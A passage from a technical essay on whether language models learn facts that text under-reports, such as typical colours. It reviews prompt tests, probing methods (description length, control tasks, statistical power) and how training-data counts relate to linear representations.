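| GPT-3 Ada | 350 million | 20.2% | 19.7% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 30.8% | 32.3% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 39.9% | 53.5% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 71.2% | 82.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 34.8% | 53.0% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 44.4% | 73.2% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 53.0% | 80.8% |

(OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of the GPT-3 models, so those are outside estimates.)

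The largest models clearly did better than the text counts and, unlike the smaller Ada, resembled people more than the text. With five examples, Ada's rankings for these objects correlated at 42.3 with the text and 21.7 with people. The largest PaLM's rankings correlated at 57.0 with the text and 63.1 with people. Davinci and the largest PaLM differed by three objects out of 198, so there is no reason to think that one learned colours better than the other.

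For small models, the results agree with those of the earlier studies. Zhang and colleagues compared two models with fewer than 400 million parameters, and the models below 2 billion parameters in Liu and colleagues' test also did worse than the text counts. Most of the improvement came at model sizes that nobody had tested for this before.

The small models had an easier test in Paik and colleagues' study, because each was scored on its best of several prompts. Ten independent guesses among eleven colours would include the right one 61% of the time. A model's answers to ten similar prompts are far from independent, but choosing the best one still inflates its score. When Liu and colleagues gave the larger RoBERTa their single prompt without examples, its accuracy on all 521 objects fell from 37.6% to 7.3%, slightly worse than guessing. Davinci scored 55.5% on the same test. With the same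 prompt for both, the gap between small and large models was therefore even wider than the published comparison suggests.

But RoBERTa's 7.3% doesn't show that it had learned nothing about colours, since it did much better with other prompts. Davinci's accuracy also varied with the wording, rising to 62.2% when the prompt was "It is common sense that the color of most bananas are". Its accuracy dropped to 22.5% when "few" replaced "most" in the original prompt, and to 14.0% when "no" did. The typical colour is the wrong answer to the "few" and "no" prompts, so these drops are a good sign. A model that had learned only which colour words appear next to "banana" would not be expected to change its answer.

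With five examples, the smallest PaLM scored 53.0%, the same as the largest PaLM scored without any, even though the largest has 67 times as many parameters. The examples didn't give the colour of the object in question, so presumably they mostly showed the model what sort of answer to give. Without examples, the largest PaLM scored only nine points higher than the text counts, so someone who tested it only that way would have missed most of what it could do.

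The GPT-3 models also differ in their training data, which ran to June 2021 for Davinci but stopped in October 2019 for the three smaller models. PaLM gives a cleaner comparison, because models in the same family generally train on the same text. If the three PaLM models did, they all faced the same reporting bias, yet accuracy with five examples rose from 53.0% for the smallest to 80.8% for the largest. Missing text then can't explain why the smallest model failed on colours that the largest one learned, although a small model may need a fact to appear more often before it learns it.

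The tests don't show how the large models learned the colours. Liu and colleagues note that text may give an object's typical colour in longer passages, which counts of neighbouring words miss. A large model might remember such passages better than a small one, or it might have inferred the colours from hints. Either way it overcame the bias in the simple counts, but it learned something nobody had stated only if it inferred the colours.

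Davinci is unlikely to have memorised the test, because Paik and colleagues released CoDa in October 2021, after the model's training data ended. Liu and colleagues looked at ten wrong answers from the largest PaLM and thought that only one, red picnic baskets, was clearly a mistake. In another, the model answered yellow for mangoes, where CoDa has orange. A score of about 80% may be close to the highest achievable on this test.

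### Impossible events and unlikely ones

In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues tested what models learn about events using pairs of sentences. In some pairs, one sentence describes something impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In others, one sentence describes something merely unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Swapping the nouns leaves the words the same, so a model can't succeed just by preferring common words.

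The five models ranged from BERT to MPT, a 30-billion-parameter model from 2023. On average, they gave the more plausible sentence a higher probability in 96% of the pairs with an impossible event, but in only 78% of the pairs with an unlikely one. People's ratings favoured the more plausible sentence in 100% of the pairs with an impossible event and 95% of the pairs with an unlikely one. Larger models did better on unlikely events, and MPT reached 84%.

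The study also used a simple text count to measure how strongly each verb is associated with its subject and object in a large corpus. The count picked the right sentence for 66% of the pairs with an impossible event and did no better than chance on the others. So the models had learned a good deal more than these associations.

Kauf and colleagues offer reporting bias as one explanation for the gap. Text over-reports unusual events but not impossible ones, so a model would learn what can't happen more easily than what seldom does. But there are other explanations. A model could learn that the verb "buy" requires a subject that can act without learning much about shopping. The unlikely events were also harder for people, and in a few pairs people's ratings contradicted the answer key. For example, people thought it slightly more plausible that a dentist would assist an orderly than the reverse.

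A second set of sentences helps separate some of these explanations, using pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". In these pairs, the less plausible event is still possible and the subject can always act. The models averaged 89% and people 99%, so the models had some trouble with unlikely events even when people found them easy.

Kauf and colleagues didn't count how often the events in their sentences appear in text, so their results can't show that reporting bias caused the errors. Reporting bias seems unlikely to explain some of them. Only two of the five models scored "The principal scolded the child" above "The child scolded the principal", yet it is hard to believe writers report children scolding principals more often than the reverse. A better test would use pairs in which the less likely event appears more often in text, such as a plane crashing rather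 than landing.

### Text-only models in 2025 and 2026

Most leading models are now trained on images as well as text. They may give the right colour for every common fruit, but their answers don't show how much of that a model could learn from text alone. Recent studies therefore compare text-only models with models also trained on images.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,400 concepts. The human ratings came from two large sets of norms covering properties such as a word's emotional tone and how strongly people connect it with each sense or with movements of different body parts. The models resembled people most on properties unrelated to the senses or movement, less on sensory properties, and least on properties related to movement. Models whose training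 included images were closer to people on visual properties.

This fits the idea that text leaves out much of what people learn through their bodies, but it isn't a direct test of reporting bias. A rating of how strongly "thunder" involves hearing isn't the kind of fact that a writer states or omits, and comparing a model only with people can't show whether its answers match what the text says. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), also raised the possibility that partial access to the senses is enough for human-like concepts.

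Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, regard comparing models trained with and without images as a way to distinguish what people learn through language from what they learn through the senses. For that purpose, the two models should differ as little as possible apart from the images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, used pairs in which developers had built one model by adding images to the other.

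They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions about sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell. One asks which fruit has the roughest skin, and another whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. The answers are close to the under-reported facts discussed here, since few people would bother to write down that frying is louder. The results below are for two large text-only models and for the version of one of them that also learned from images.

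| | Questions about sight | Questions about the other senses |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85.2% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, text only | 54.6% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2-72B, text only | 52.8% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, text and images | 54.5% | 87.5% |

The text-only models did nearly as well as people on questions about sound, touch, taste and smell. This is good evidence that a large model can learn many ordinary facts about the senses by reading, though choosing among four answers is easier than producing one. Yang and colleagues also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to suggest questions, which people then filtered and revised, so the set may favour facts that language models already handle well. The human scores came from only seven graduate students.

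Questions about sight were much harder for the models, but images made little difference. In the four pairs of models given this test, the version with images scored on average only 2.3 points higher overall. *Language with vision* (2023) similarly reports that adding images improved a version of BERT considerably when it had little text to learn from, but hardly at all when it had a lot.

Many of the questions about sight ask the model to imagine a change, such as turning the digit 7 by 45 degrees or folding a rectangle. Few people write the answers down, but someone who knows what the shapes look like can work them out. The low scores could therefore come from poor spatial reasoning rather than missing facts. The models did comparatively well on colours. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and reasoning has improved so much since then that the scores on these questions are probably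 out of date.

Yang and colleagues' other test checked whether the models' vectors for 349 words for sensations were each closer to a synonym's vector than to an antonym's, for instance whether "dry" was closer to "waterless" than to "wet". Guessing would score 50%. BERT scored highest, at 72%, and a version of BERT also trained on images scored 64%. Many failures involved a rare synonym, or an antonym with a similar spelling, as when "sugarless" was closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened". Words with opposite meanings also appear in much the same sentences, which makes their vectors similar. A model can fail this test and still answer correctly when asked whether a towel is wet or dry.

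BERT also made mistakes of this kind in its answers. Given a sentence about hummingbirds with a blank for what sort of birds they are, the smaller BERT model gave "largest" a probability of 47% and "smallest" 13%. Writers often mention that hummingbirds are tiny, so reporting bias is a poor explanation for this error. BERT more likely learned that the sentence needed a word about size without learning which one.

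The properties a model lists for a concept can also differ from what its representations contain. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of concepts, using 21 models instead, including some of the most advanced. For abstract concepts, the models' lists differed greatly from people's in how much they drew on the senses, feelings and social life. Yet the researchers found some features corresponding to these kinds of experience inside two versions of Google's Gemma 3. People also leave obvious properties off their lists, so a missing property is weak evidence that a person or a model doesn't know it.

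These newer studies compare models with people but don't include text counts. A researcher could add them by testing a text-only OLMo model on CoDa, counting the colours in the model's training text, and repeating this for several model sizes. The test should use the same few prompts for every object, with and without examples, and report the average score as well as the best. If the model gives the wrong colour mainly for objects whose colours its training text also misrepresents, reporting bias becomes a much more likely cause of the errors.

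## Training a probe and checking that it could have succeeded

The result of a prompt test depends on which phrases people commonly use, so a researcher who wants to find out what a model has learned about bananas may do better to train a probe. But a probe has to be trained on its own task, often with a few hundred examples or fewer, and it can fail at that task even if the model has learned the relevant information.

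### When prompting isn't enough

In one of their questions, Gekhman and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and in 1,000 attempts it never produced the full answer, "Volvo Buses". A linear probe on the model's representations scored both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all four wrong answers.

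Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model's word probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, and the probe did so in all eight. Gekhman and colleagues also showed the model each answer and measured how likely it was to reply "True", which ranked five pairs correctly. Across three models and four types of question, this method did better than either score based on the probability of writing the answer, though never as well as the probe. So before training a probe for the colour of bananas, measuring how likely the model is to reply "True" to "Bananas are usually yellow" is worthwhile.

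Their training method is useful for under-reported facts too. They trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions, mostly ones the model had answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one that the model had also produced. If the model hasn't learned an answer, a probe can't learn to tell right from wrong from its representations. Someone studying colours could likewise train on objects whose colours the model gives correctly and test on the rest. If she trains mostly on under-reported colours and the model never learned them, her probe will learn from noise.

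All the facts in that study were encyclopedic, so the results don't show that models have learned facts people rarely write down.

Some models also require a probe because they don't predict words. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with captions, can't complete a sentence, so researchers need a probe to compare it with a text-only model.

### Early failures blamed on missing text

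Lucy and Gauthier (2017), in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, tested GloVe and word2vec, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. They took 775 features from the CSLB norms, such as "is chewy" and "has whiskers", and trained a separate linear probe for each to predict which of 597 things have it. They scored the probes with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right) with recall *R* (the share of true cases it finds):

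F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

They expected sensory features to score worse than features about function or category. Sensory features did score worse in two of the three sets of vectors, where the 95% confidence intervals for the gap between the medians were 8 to 24 points and 7 to 21 points. In the third set, the interval was −1 to 16 points, and functional features scored far below sensory ones. Scores also varied a great deal within each kind of feature. For example, "is juicy" scored above 50% and "is chewy" scored below, though both describe what food is like to eat.

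GloVe and word2vec tended to fail on the same features, with a correlation of 0.83 between their scores, even though they were trained on different text. Lucy and Gauthier give two explanations but could not tell which was correct. Both methods may miss the same information because both rely on which words occur together, or the norms may be wrong about the same features in both tests.

The second explanation could account for large errors, because these norms contain only what people thought to mention. Suppose ten things are chewy but the norms list only five of them, and a probe correctly picks out all ten. Its recall is 100% but its precision is 50%, so its F1 is 67%, which makes a perfect probe look as if it is missing a third of the information.

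BERT did much better two years later. Da and Kasai (2019), in *Cracking the Contextual Commonsense Code*, used the same norms but gave BERT whole sentences, such as "A shirt is made of cotton", and trained linear probes on its representation of each sentence. These are the median F1 scores:

| Kind of feature | GloVe | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 46.2 | 83.3 |
| Other senses | 49.0 | 80.0 |
| Function | 44.4 | 78.3 |
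| Encyclopedic | 38.9 | 76.2 |
| Category | 89.1 | 100 |
| All features | 46.1 | 82.7 |

Some of BERT's improvement over GloVe may come from the sentences it is given. BERT's representation covers both the thing and the feature, so the probe only has to judge whether they go together, while a GloVe vector covers one word.

Da and Kasai suggest that BERT did worse on "is chewy" and "has a strong smell" because people seldom write such things. They didn't count how often such statements appear in text, and their table doesn't fit this explanation very well, since visual features scored slightly higher than functional ones. BERT also failed to fit "is a toy" perfectly. They call this surprising because such statements should be common in text, yet they suggest reporting bias as a possible cause there too. Reporting bias is a more plausible explanation for "breathes", but people who list an animal's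 features probably leave out breathing as well, so the labels may be at fault.

They did check whether the probe was the problem. When they added information from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, the median rose from 82.7 to 90.7. They concluded that BERT lacked the features and that the probe was capable enough. But the test shows only that the probe could use the missing information in the form ConceptNet supplied. BERT might have had the same information in a form that a linear probe couldn't use.

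#### Objects, actions and properties

Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019), in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, fixed the problem with the labels by having three people judge each of the 25,700 pairs formed from 514 objects and 50 properties. A property no longer counted as false just because nobody had mentioned it. They also collected judgments about objects in photographs, including what people do with them, such as wearing boots, kicking them off or lacing them up.

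Forbes and colleagues then tested whether models could match objects with properties, objects with actions, and actions with properties. The last requires inferring, for example, that something you plug in uses electricity. They thought this would be hard to learn from text, because people rarely spell out such obvious connections. The scores below are F1 over all the pairs in each test.

| Task | Random guesses | Majority answer | BERT | Human expert |
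|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and properties, from names | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Objects and properties, from photographs | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Objects and actions | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Actions and properties | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

(Neither BERT nor the expert saw the photographs, which only the people supplying the labels used.)

BERT did badly on actions and properties, but the expert did hardly better, probably because the labels came from particular objects. If people listed "pick up" for an expensive laptop, then "pick up" goes with "expensive" in the data, and nobody could guess that from the words alone. Forbes and colleagues stress a different average, for which they calculate F1 separately for each action or property. By that measure, the expert scored 0.65 for actions and 0.67 for properties, while BERT scored 0.36 and 0.25. But the expert answered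 only 50 items per task, so with 50 properties, the score for each one is based on very few answers.

They also compared BERT's score for each property and action with how often the word for it appears in Google's web data, and found no clear relationship. They inferred that improvement would require new designs rather than more data. That inference was too strong, because the frequency of "squishy" is a poor measure of how often people write that any particular thing is squishy, which is the count that matters for reporting bias. Larger text-only models have since learned many typical colours that smaller ones got wrong.

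Their BERT result isn't from a probe in the strict sense either, because they retrained the whole model on the task. Retraining can teach a model things it didn't know, so it makes a success harder to interpret. It may not make a failure more convincing here, because the photographs covered only 80 kinds of object, 64 for training and 16 for testing, which is not much to learn from.

### How much data a probe needs

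In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik and colleagues ran the prompt tests and also trained probes on the colours in CoDa. They froze each model and trained a small neural network to predict people's colour ratings for an object from the model's representation of a phrase naming it. They used 311 objects for training, 103 for adjusting the method and the rest for testing. They repeated the training with ten different training-set sizes, from 1 to 311 objects, because a probe's final accuracy doesn't measure how hard the information was to extract.

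Minimum description length combines the two in one score. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed it for probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Imagine that Alice has to send Bob the labels for a list of objects, and that both of them already have the model's representations. She sends the first few labels in full. Bob trains a probe on those and uses it to predict the next batch, and Alice then needs to send only enough information to correct his predictions. He retrains on everything received so far, and they continue to the end of the list. The total number of bits she sends is

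*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *C* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(next batch),

where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first batch, *C* is the number of possible labels, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first *i* batches gives to the correct labels in the next one.

Suppose there are 80 animals with yes-or-no labels, and two models whose probes end up equally accurate.

| Batch | Model A: probability of right label | Bits | Model B: probability of right label | Bits |
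|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 50% | 10.0 | 50% | 10.0 |
| Next 10 | 80% | 3.2 | 50% | 10.0 |
| Next 20 | 90% | 3.0 | 60% | 14.7 |
| Last 40 | 95% | 3.0 | 95% | 3.0 |
| Total | | 19.2 | | 37.7 |

Both probes reach 95% accuracy, but model B's description length is nearly twice as long because its probe needed more examples to get there. With only 20 animals, model B's probe would still perform at chance, and the researcher might conclude that the model had no information about them.

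This version of the score is called the online code. A second version, the variational code, adds a penalty for the probe's complexity to a penalty for its errors. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) explains that description length reflects the effort needed to reach a given accuracy, through either a more complex probe or more data. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a 2018 finding that the variational code often gives loose estimates, while the online code gives much tighter ones that better match how well a model generalises.

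Paik and colleagues were predicting whole distributions of colours, so their scores add up prediction errors instead of bits. These are their results for the best model of each type:

| | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length, 13 training objects | 2.80 | 2.95 | 2.79 |
| Description length, 311 training objects | 45.07 | 42.08 | 27.22 |
| Agreement with people, 13 training objects | 40.7 | 42.7 | 45.5 |
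| Agreement with people, 311 training objects | 54.0 | 54.9 | 63.9 |
| Training objects needed to bring the error down to 0.1 | more than 311 | more than 311 | 165 |

Lower is better for description length, and higher is better for agreement, which is a rank correlation on objects the probe hadn't seen. Description length grows with the number of objects, so the first two rows can't be compared directly with each other. Dividing it by the number of objects gives an average error, which falls from 0.215 with 13 objects to 0.145 with 311 for GPT-2, and from 0.215 to 0.088 for CLIP.

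With 13 objects, description length shows no difference between a model that has learned from pictures and one that hasn't. Agreement with people is already slightly higher for CLIP, but a gap of three to five points would be easy to dismiss. The difference is clear with the full training set. A probe also succeeds there, which shows that the labels and the method are good enough for a probe to work.

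Probes on the text-only models agreed with people considerably better after training on 311 objects than after training on 13, so these models' representations contain some information about colour. However, a probe trained on 311 objects can extract less colour information from them than from CLIP.

Paik and colleagues attribute CLIP's advantage to its training on images, but its training text and prompts also differed from those of the other models. CLIP learned from captions, and a BERT trained only on captions had also done better on colours than the ordinary BERT. CLIP received prompts like "a photo of an apple", while the other models received prompts like "Most apples are". A fairer comparison would include a text-only model trained on CLIP's captions.

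### Random models and arbitrary labels

As a baseline, Paik and colleagues included versions of RoBERTa and CLIP with random parameters. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe might learn that names containing "fire" tend to go with red and predict the right color for a fire hydrant.

A linear probe can do well on some tasks even when the network is random. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed pairs of numbers through a random network and trained a linear probe to recover them from the output. With about 100 output features, the probe recovered the numbers almost perfectly. They also prove that a linear probe can recover a property from any wide enough random network, provided that the property depends on the input in a suitably regular way. The colour of bananas doesn't depend on the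 letters in "banana" in this way, so a probe trained on a random language model should do badly on objects it hasn't seen. If it does well, the training and test objects probably share something that lets the probe predict the answers.

Their experiments also suggest one way a linear probe could miss information. With 1,024 features, the probe recovered both numbers perfectly from trained and random networks alike, but the numbers explained 99% of the variation in one trained network's features and only about 20% in the random one's. A property can therefore be linearly readable even if it explains little of the variation in the representation. Reading such a property may require large weights, which researchers usually penalise to stop a probe from fitting noise. Before reporting a failure, they should try a weaker penalty and rescale the features.

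Kutluozen and colleagues, who studied vision models, propose further tests of whether a property dominates a representation. Failing these tests doesn't establish that the information is absent, because a property the model encodes accurately along a curve would also fail them.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another comparison, called a control task. The researcher gives each word a label chosen at random and trains the same probe to predict those labels. If the probe predicts the random labels almost as well as the real ones, it may be memorising words, and its success on the real task is weak evidence about the model.

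Control tasks mainly guard against false successes, but they can also help interpret failures. If a probe can't learn even arbitrary labels for words in its training data, it may be too simple, its training may have gone wrong, or the vectors may barely differ from word to word. Its failure on the real task then isn't evidence of what the model encodes about bananas. The probe should do no better than chance on arbitrary labels for objects it hasn't seen, so a higher score is a sign of leakage.

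### A property that people do write about

Neither of these comparisons shows that the method would detect the fact if the model encoded it. To check that, the researcher needs a positive control, a well-reported property that the model almost certainly encodes and that should be about as hard to probe. She tests for it using the same objects, number of labels and probe. If the probe detects this property but misses the under-reported one, a general fault in the method becomes less likely.

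The early studies had controls of a sort, but they were too easy. BERT's perfect median on categories shows that Da and Kasai's method worked, but members of a category such as "bird" are alike in many ways, while chewy things may have little else in common. In Forbes and colleagues' test of objects and actions, always giving the majority answer scored 0.82, so BERT's 0.88 was only slightly better.

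A better control for under-reported colours would be typical colours that text reports correctly. In Google's book data, the colour word used most often with an object was right for about 87 of CoDa's 198 objects with one typical colour and wrong for about 111. A researcher could compare the probe's results on these two groups after matching them for how often text mentions the objects and how much people agree on their colours. If the probe does badly on both, the problem probably isn't specific to under-reported colours.

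For spleens, the obvious control is having a backbone. Nearly all animals with a backbone have a spleen, other animals don't, and books on animals often mention backbones. But this close match also creates a problem for the main test, because a probe trained on animals labelled "spleen" or "no spleen" could succeed by using the model's information about which animals have backbones. The probe would learn the connection with spleens from the labels, and the model might never have learned anything about spleens.

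Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use features that are merely correlated with the property it is meant to detect, even when it doesn't need them. They assume that other features of the representation separate the two classes perfectly. A standard way to train a linear classifier is to find the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest examples. If the correlated features also separate those nearest examples, using them widens the margin, so the probe will use them even though they don't improve its accuracy on the training data.

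The same habit can cause a false failure. If most of the yellow things in the training set are fruit, the probe may partly learn to detect fruit, and then do badly on school buses even though the model represents their colour. Including several kinds of thing in each colour reduces this risk.

For spleens, it would be better to probe statements, as Da and Kasai did. The researcher trains a probe to tell true sentences about other body parts, such as "A trout has gills", from false ones, such as "A wasp has gills", and then tests it on sentences about spleens. This way, the probe can't learn from the labels which animals have spleens. Sentences about backbones, also left out of the training, make a good control because the right answers are almost the same as for spleens.

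### Layers, positions and nonlinear probes

Forbes and colleagues took BERT's representation from the last layer, at a marker placed at the start of every input and meant to summarise it. This was common practice in 2019, but the last layer is often not the best one to probe. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, probed every layer of BERT and the smallest GPT-2 for distinctions such as whether sentences referred to men or women. When only some of the sentences contained a clue, the last layer was never the best, and choosing the best layer raised the score by 0.9 to 6 points. In five of eight cases, the best layer was the first or second. That probably reflects the task, since a word like "woman" reveals the answer immediately. A fact the model has to recall about an object may be easier to find in later layers.

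The result can also depend on which word's representation the probe uses. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its representation of "bananas" in "Most bananas are" can't reflect the word "are", which hints that a description comes next. The representation at "are" might therefore contain the colour when the one at "bananas" doesn't. In a more extreme case, the text-only models showed some knowledge of what things look like only after they had written a continuation. A researcher should at least try the object's last word, the last word of the prompt, and an average over all the words.

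Trying many combinations of layer and position makes it likely that one will do well by luck. Hai and Li ran sets of 24 tests on pure noise, using a standard significance test without correction, and 83% to 95% of the sets had at least one positive result. The usual precaution is to choose the layer and position using one set of objects and report the score on another, as Gekhman and colleagues did.

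If the linear probe still finds nothing, the information may be encoded nonlinearly. Paik and colleagues avoided this problem by using a small neural network as their probe. But with a small sample, flexible probes can do worse than linear ones. Hai and Li compared the two in 72 settings with 300 sentences each. The linear probe detected the signal in 69, a small neural network in 53, and another common nonlinear method in 46. The neural network beat the linear probe by more than half a point in only four settings. If a linear probe has failed, a nonlinear probe that also fails therefore adds little evidence unless the sample is large. A nonlinear probe that succeeds needs its own control task, because flexible probes are better at memorising.

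### How many test objects are enough

CoDa's test set has 41 objects with one typical colour. Suppose a probe names the right colour for 40% of them. The standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 41) ≈ 0.077,

and 1.96 standard errors give a 95% margin of about 15 points either way. The probe's true accuracy could be anywhere from 25% to 55%. At the bottom of that range it does much worse than the counts from Google's book data, which gave the right colour for 43.9% of such objects, and at the top it does clearly better. The test can't show whether the model has overcome the reporting bias in those counts or made it worse.

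The researcher would need about 370 test objects to reduce the margin to 5 points, but CoDa has only 198 objects with one typical colour, including those used for training. She could rotate the objects between training and testing so that each is tested once, which would reduce the margin to about 7 points.

Comparing two models on the same objects can help, because only the objects on which their results differ matter. Suppose that, out of 41 objects, the first model's probe is right on nine that the second's gets wrong, and wrong on three that the second's gets right. The first probe is nearly 15 percentage points more accurate. But if the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen by chance about 15% of the time, so even a gap of this size isn't good evidence of a difference.

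Repeating the training with different random seeds doesn't solve the problem, because the test objects stay the same. Hai and Li found that treating five repeats on the same data as five independent results raised the false positive rate on pure noise from the intended 5% to between 22% and 37%. Averaging over seeds still helps reduce the randomness of training, but the sample size remains 41 objects.

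### When only some examples contain a signal

Even a large test can miss a signal if few of the examples contain it. Hai and Li describe an auditor who wants to know whether a language model's representations contain information about gender. She measures her probe by its AUC, the chance that it will score a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the probe scores 1.0. On more realistic text, where about seven sentences in ten mention no demographic attribute, the same probe on the same model scores 0.70. On a sample of only 100 sentences with even fewer mentions, it scores 0.55, less than one standard error above guessing.

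If she had run only the last test, she might have certified the model as free of gender information. Hai and Li argue that researchers should conclude from such a result that the test was underpowered.

Their formula for the best possible score comes from considering one sentence from each class. Let α be the share of sentences that contain a clue, and let *s* be the distance between the centres of the two classes in the representation space, relative to how spread out each class is. Both sentences contain a clue with probability α², exactly one does with probability 2α(1 − α), and neither does with probability (1 − α)², in which case the probe can only guess. This gives

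AUC = α² Φ(*s*/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(*s*/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the classes are very far apart, both Φ terms are close to 1. With clues in 30% of sentences, the best possible score is then about 0.755, however clearly the model represents gender. Hai and Li measured scores of 0.67 to 0.73 in six models under these conditions. All six scored 1.0 when every sentence contained a clue.

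They then work out the smallest share of clues that a test can detect. For a fairly weak signal and *n* test sentences, the threshold is approximately

α* ≈ 2.05 (*z*₁₋δ + *z*₁₋γ) / (*s*√*n*),

where δ is the accepted rate of false positives, γ is the accepted chance of missing a real signal, and the *z* values come from the normal distribution. For a 5% false positive rate and an 80% chance of detection, they add up to about 2.49. With 100 sentences and *s* = 1, the threshold is 2.05 × 2.49 / 10, or about 0.51, so roughly half the sentences must contain a clue. With 400 sentences, about a quarter must.

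The formula assumes that sentences with clues form two bell-shaped clusters with the same spread, and that sentences without clues lie halfway between them and are unrelated to the labels. It also assumes equal numbers from each class and a single test sample not used in training. It describes the best possible probe, and in simulations real probes needed a share of sentences with clues about 2 to 2.5 times higher.

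The assumption about sentences without clues is the least realistic. Hai and Li trained a probe on sentences that stated a gender and then applied it to sentences that gave only a profession. The probe separated stereotypically male professions from female ones with scores of 0.69 to 0.87. This didn't affect their main results, because they had labeled those sentences at random. But in ordinary text, counting words like "he" and "she" would underestimate how much gender information the text contains.

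Hai and Li don't discuss reporting bias, but the same arithmetic may apply to it. Suppose a model has learned whether something is typically yellow for 30% of the objects in a test, and has no information about the others because nobody wrote down their colours. If the other assumptions hold, the best possible score is again about 0.755. A small test could miss the signal, and a larger one could make it look as if the model has weak information about every object, when it has good information about some and none about the others. The researcher can check for this by retraining the probe on different samples and seeing whether its correct and confident answers keep falling on the same objects.

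## Testing whether missing text caused the failure

A probe may fail mainly on properties that people seldom write about. Reporting bias would explain this, but so would anything else that makes those properties hard to learn. For example, captions rarely mention which of two animals is on the left, but "left" can also mean either the viewer's left or the animal's. A model might do badly on the word for that reason, even if every caption used it.

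The direct way to test whether missing text caused a failure is to change the training text, retrain the model and see whether the result changes. Because retraining is expensive, many studies only check whether a model has learned facts better if they appear more often in training text.

### Counts and linear representations

Merullo and colleagues made this comparison for 24 kinds of fact, such as countries' largest cities and the instruments musicians play. They wanted to know how simply a model gets from the subject of a fact to the answer. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", it computes a representation *s* of Miles Davis in a middle layer, and many layers later a representation *o* from which it predicts "trumpet". The computation in between is nonlinear, but for some kinds of fact a linear formula approximates it well:

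*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*.

To find the matrix *W* and the vector *b*, the researchers took eight examples of the same kind of fact, measured how *o* responds to small changes in *s*, and averaged the results. The same formula then has to work for every other musician.

Their main test of the formula is a score called causality. They use the formula to calculate a change to the representation of Miles Davis that should make the model answer "guitar", make that change, and check the answer. Causality is the share of these edits that produce the intended answer.

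In the OLMo models, causality rose with the average number of times the subject and the answer appeared together in training, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was weaker for counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Average causality was above 0.9 for kinds of fact whose pairs appeared together at least about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (an older open model with 6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, whether the pairs reached that count early or late in training made no difference.

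Merullo and colleagues write that linear representations form consistently "but not exclusively" above these thresholds. Some kinds of fact below the threshold have them too, so a low count doesn't show that a linear representation is missing. (Their conclusion is stronger, and says that counts below the threshold will not produce one, which doesn't fit this wording.)

A model can also answer correctly without representing the fact in this way. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given five examples, while causality was only 44%. A trained probe might still succeed, because it only has to read the constellation from the star's representation, whereas Merullo and colleagues' formula has to imitate the model's computation.

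The thresholds are a poor guide to everyday facts. When Merullo and colleagues tried eight kinds of commonsense fact, the correlation between counts and causality fell to 0.42. Treating these as eight independent data points gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.40 to 0.87, so the true correlation could easily be zero. Merullo and colleagues also doubt that co-occurrence counts capture such facts, since few texts that explain what historians do contain the phrase "researching history". For colours, a threshold of 1,000 doesn't help us predict which one the model will learn, because in trillions of words "banana" probably appears near both "yellow" and "green" many thousands of times.

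Merullo and colleagues tested whether a model's representations can be used to estimate how often two words appear together in its training text, which would be useful when that text is secret. They fitted a statistical model to GPT-J and applied it to OLMo. For pairs of words, 68% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, but always guessing the average did about as well, at 67%.

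Even the strong correlation for names doesn't show that higher counts cause linear representations, because countries differ from constellations in many ways besides how often people write about them. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because they could not afford to retrain the models on different text.

### Removing a fact from the training text

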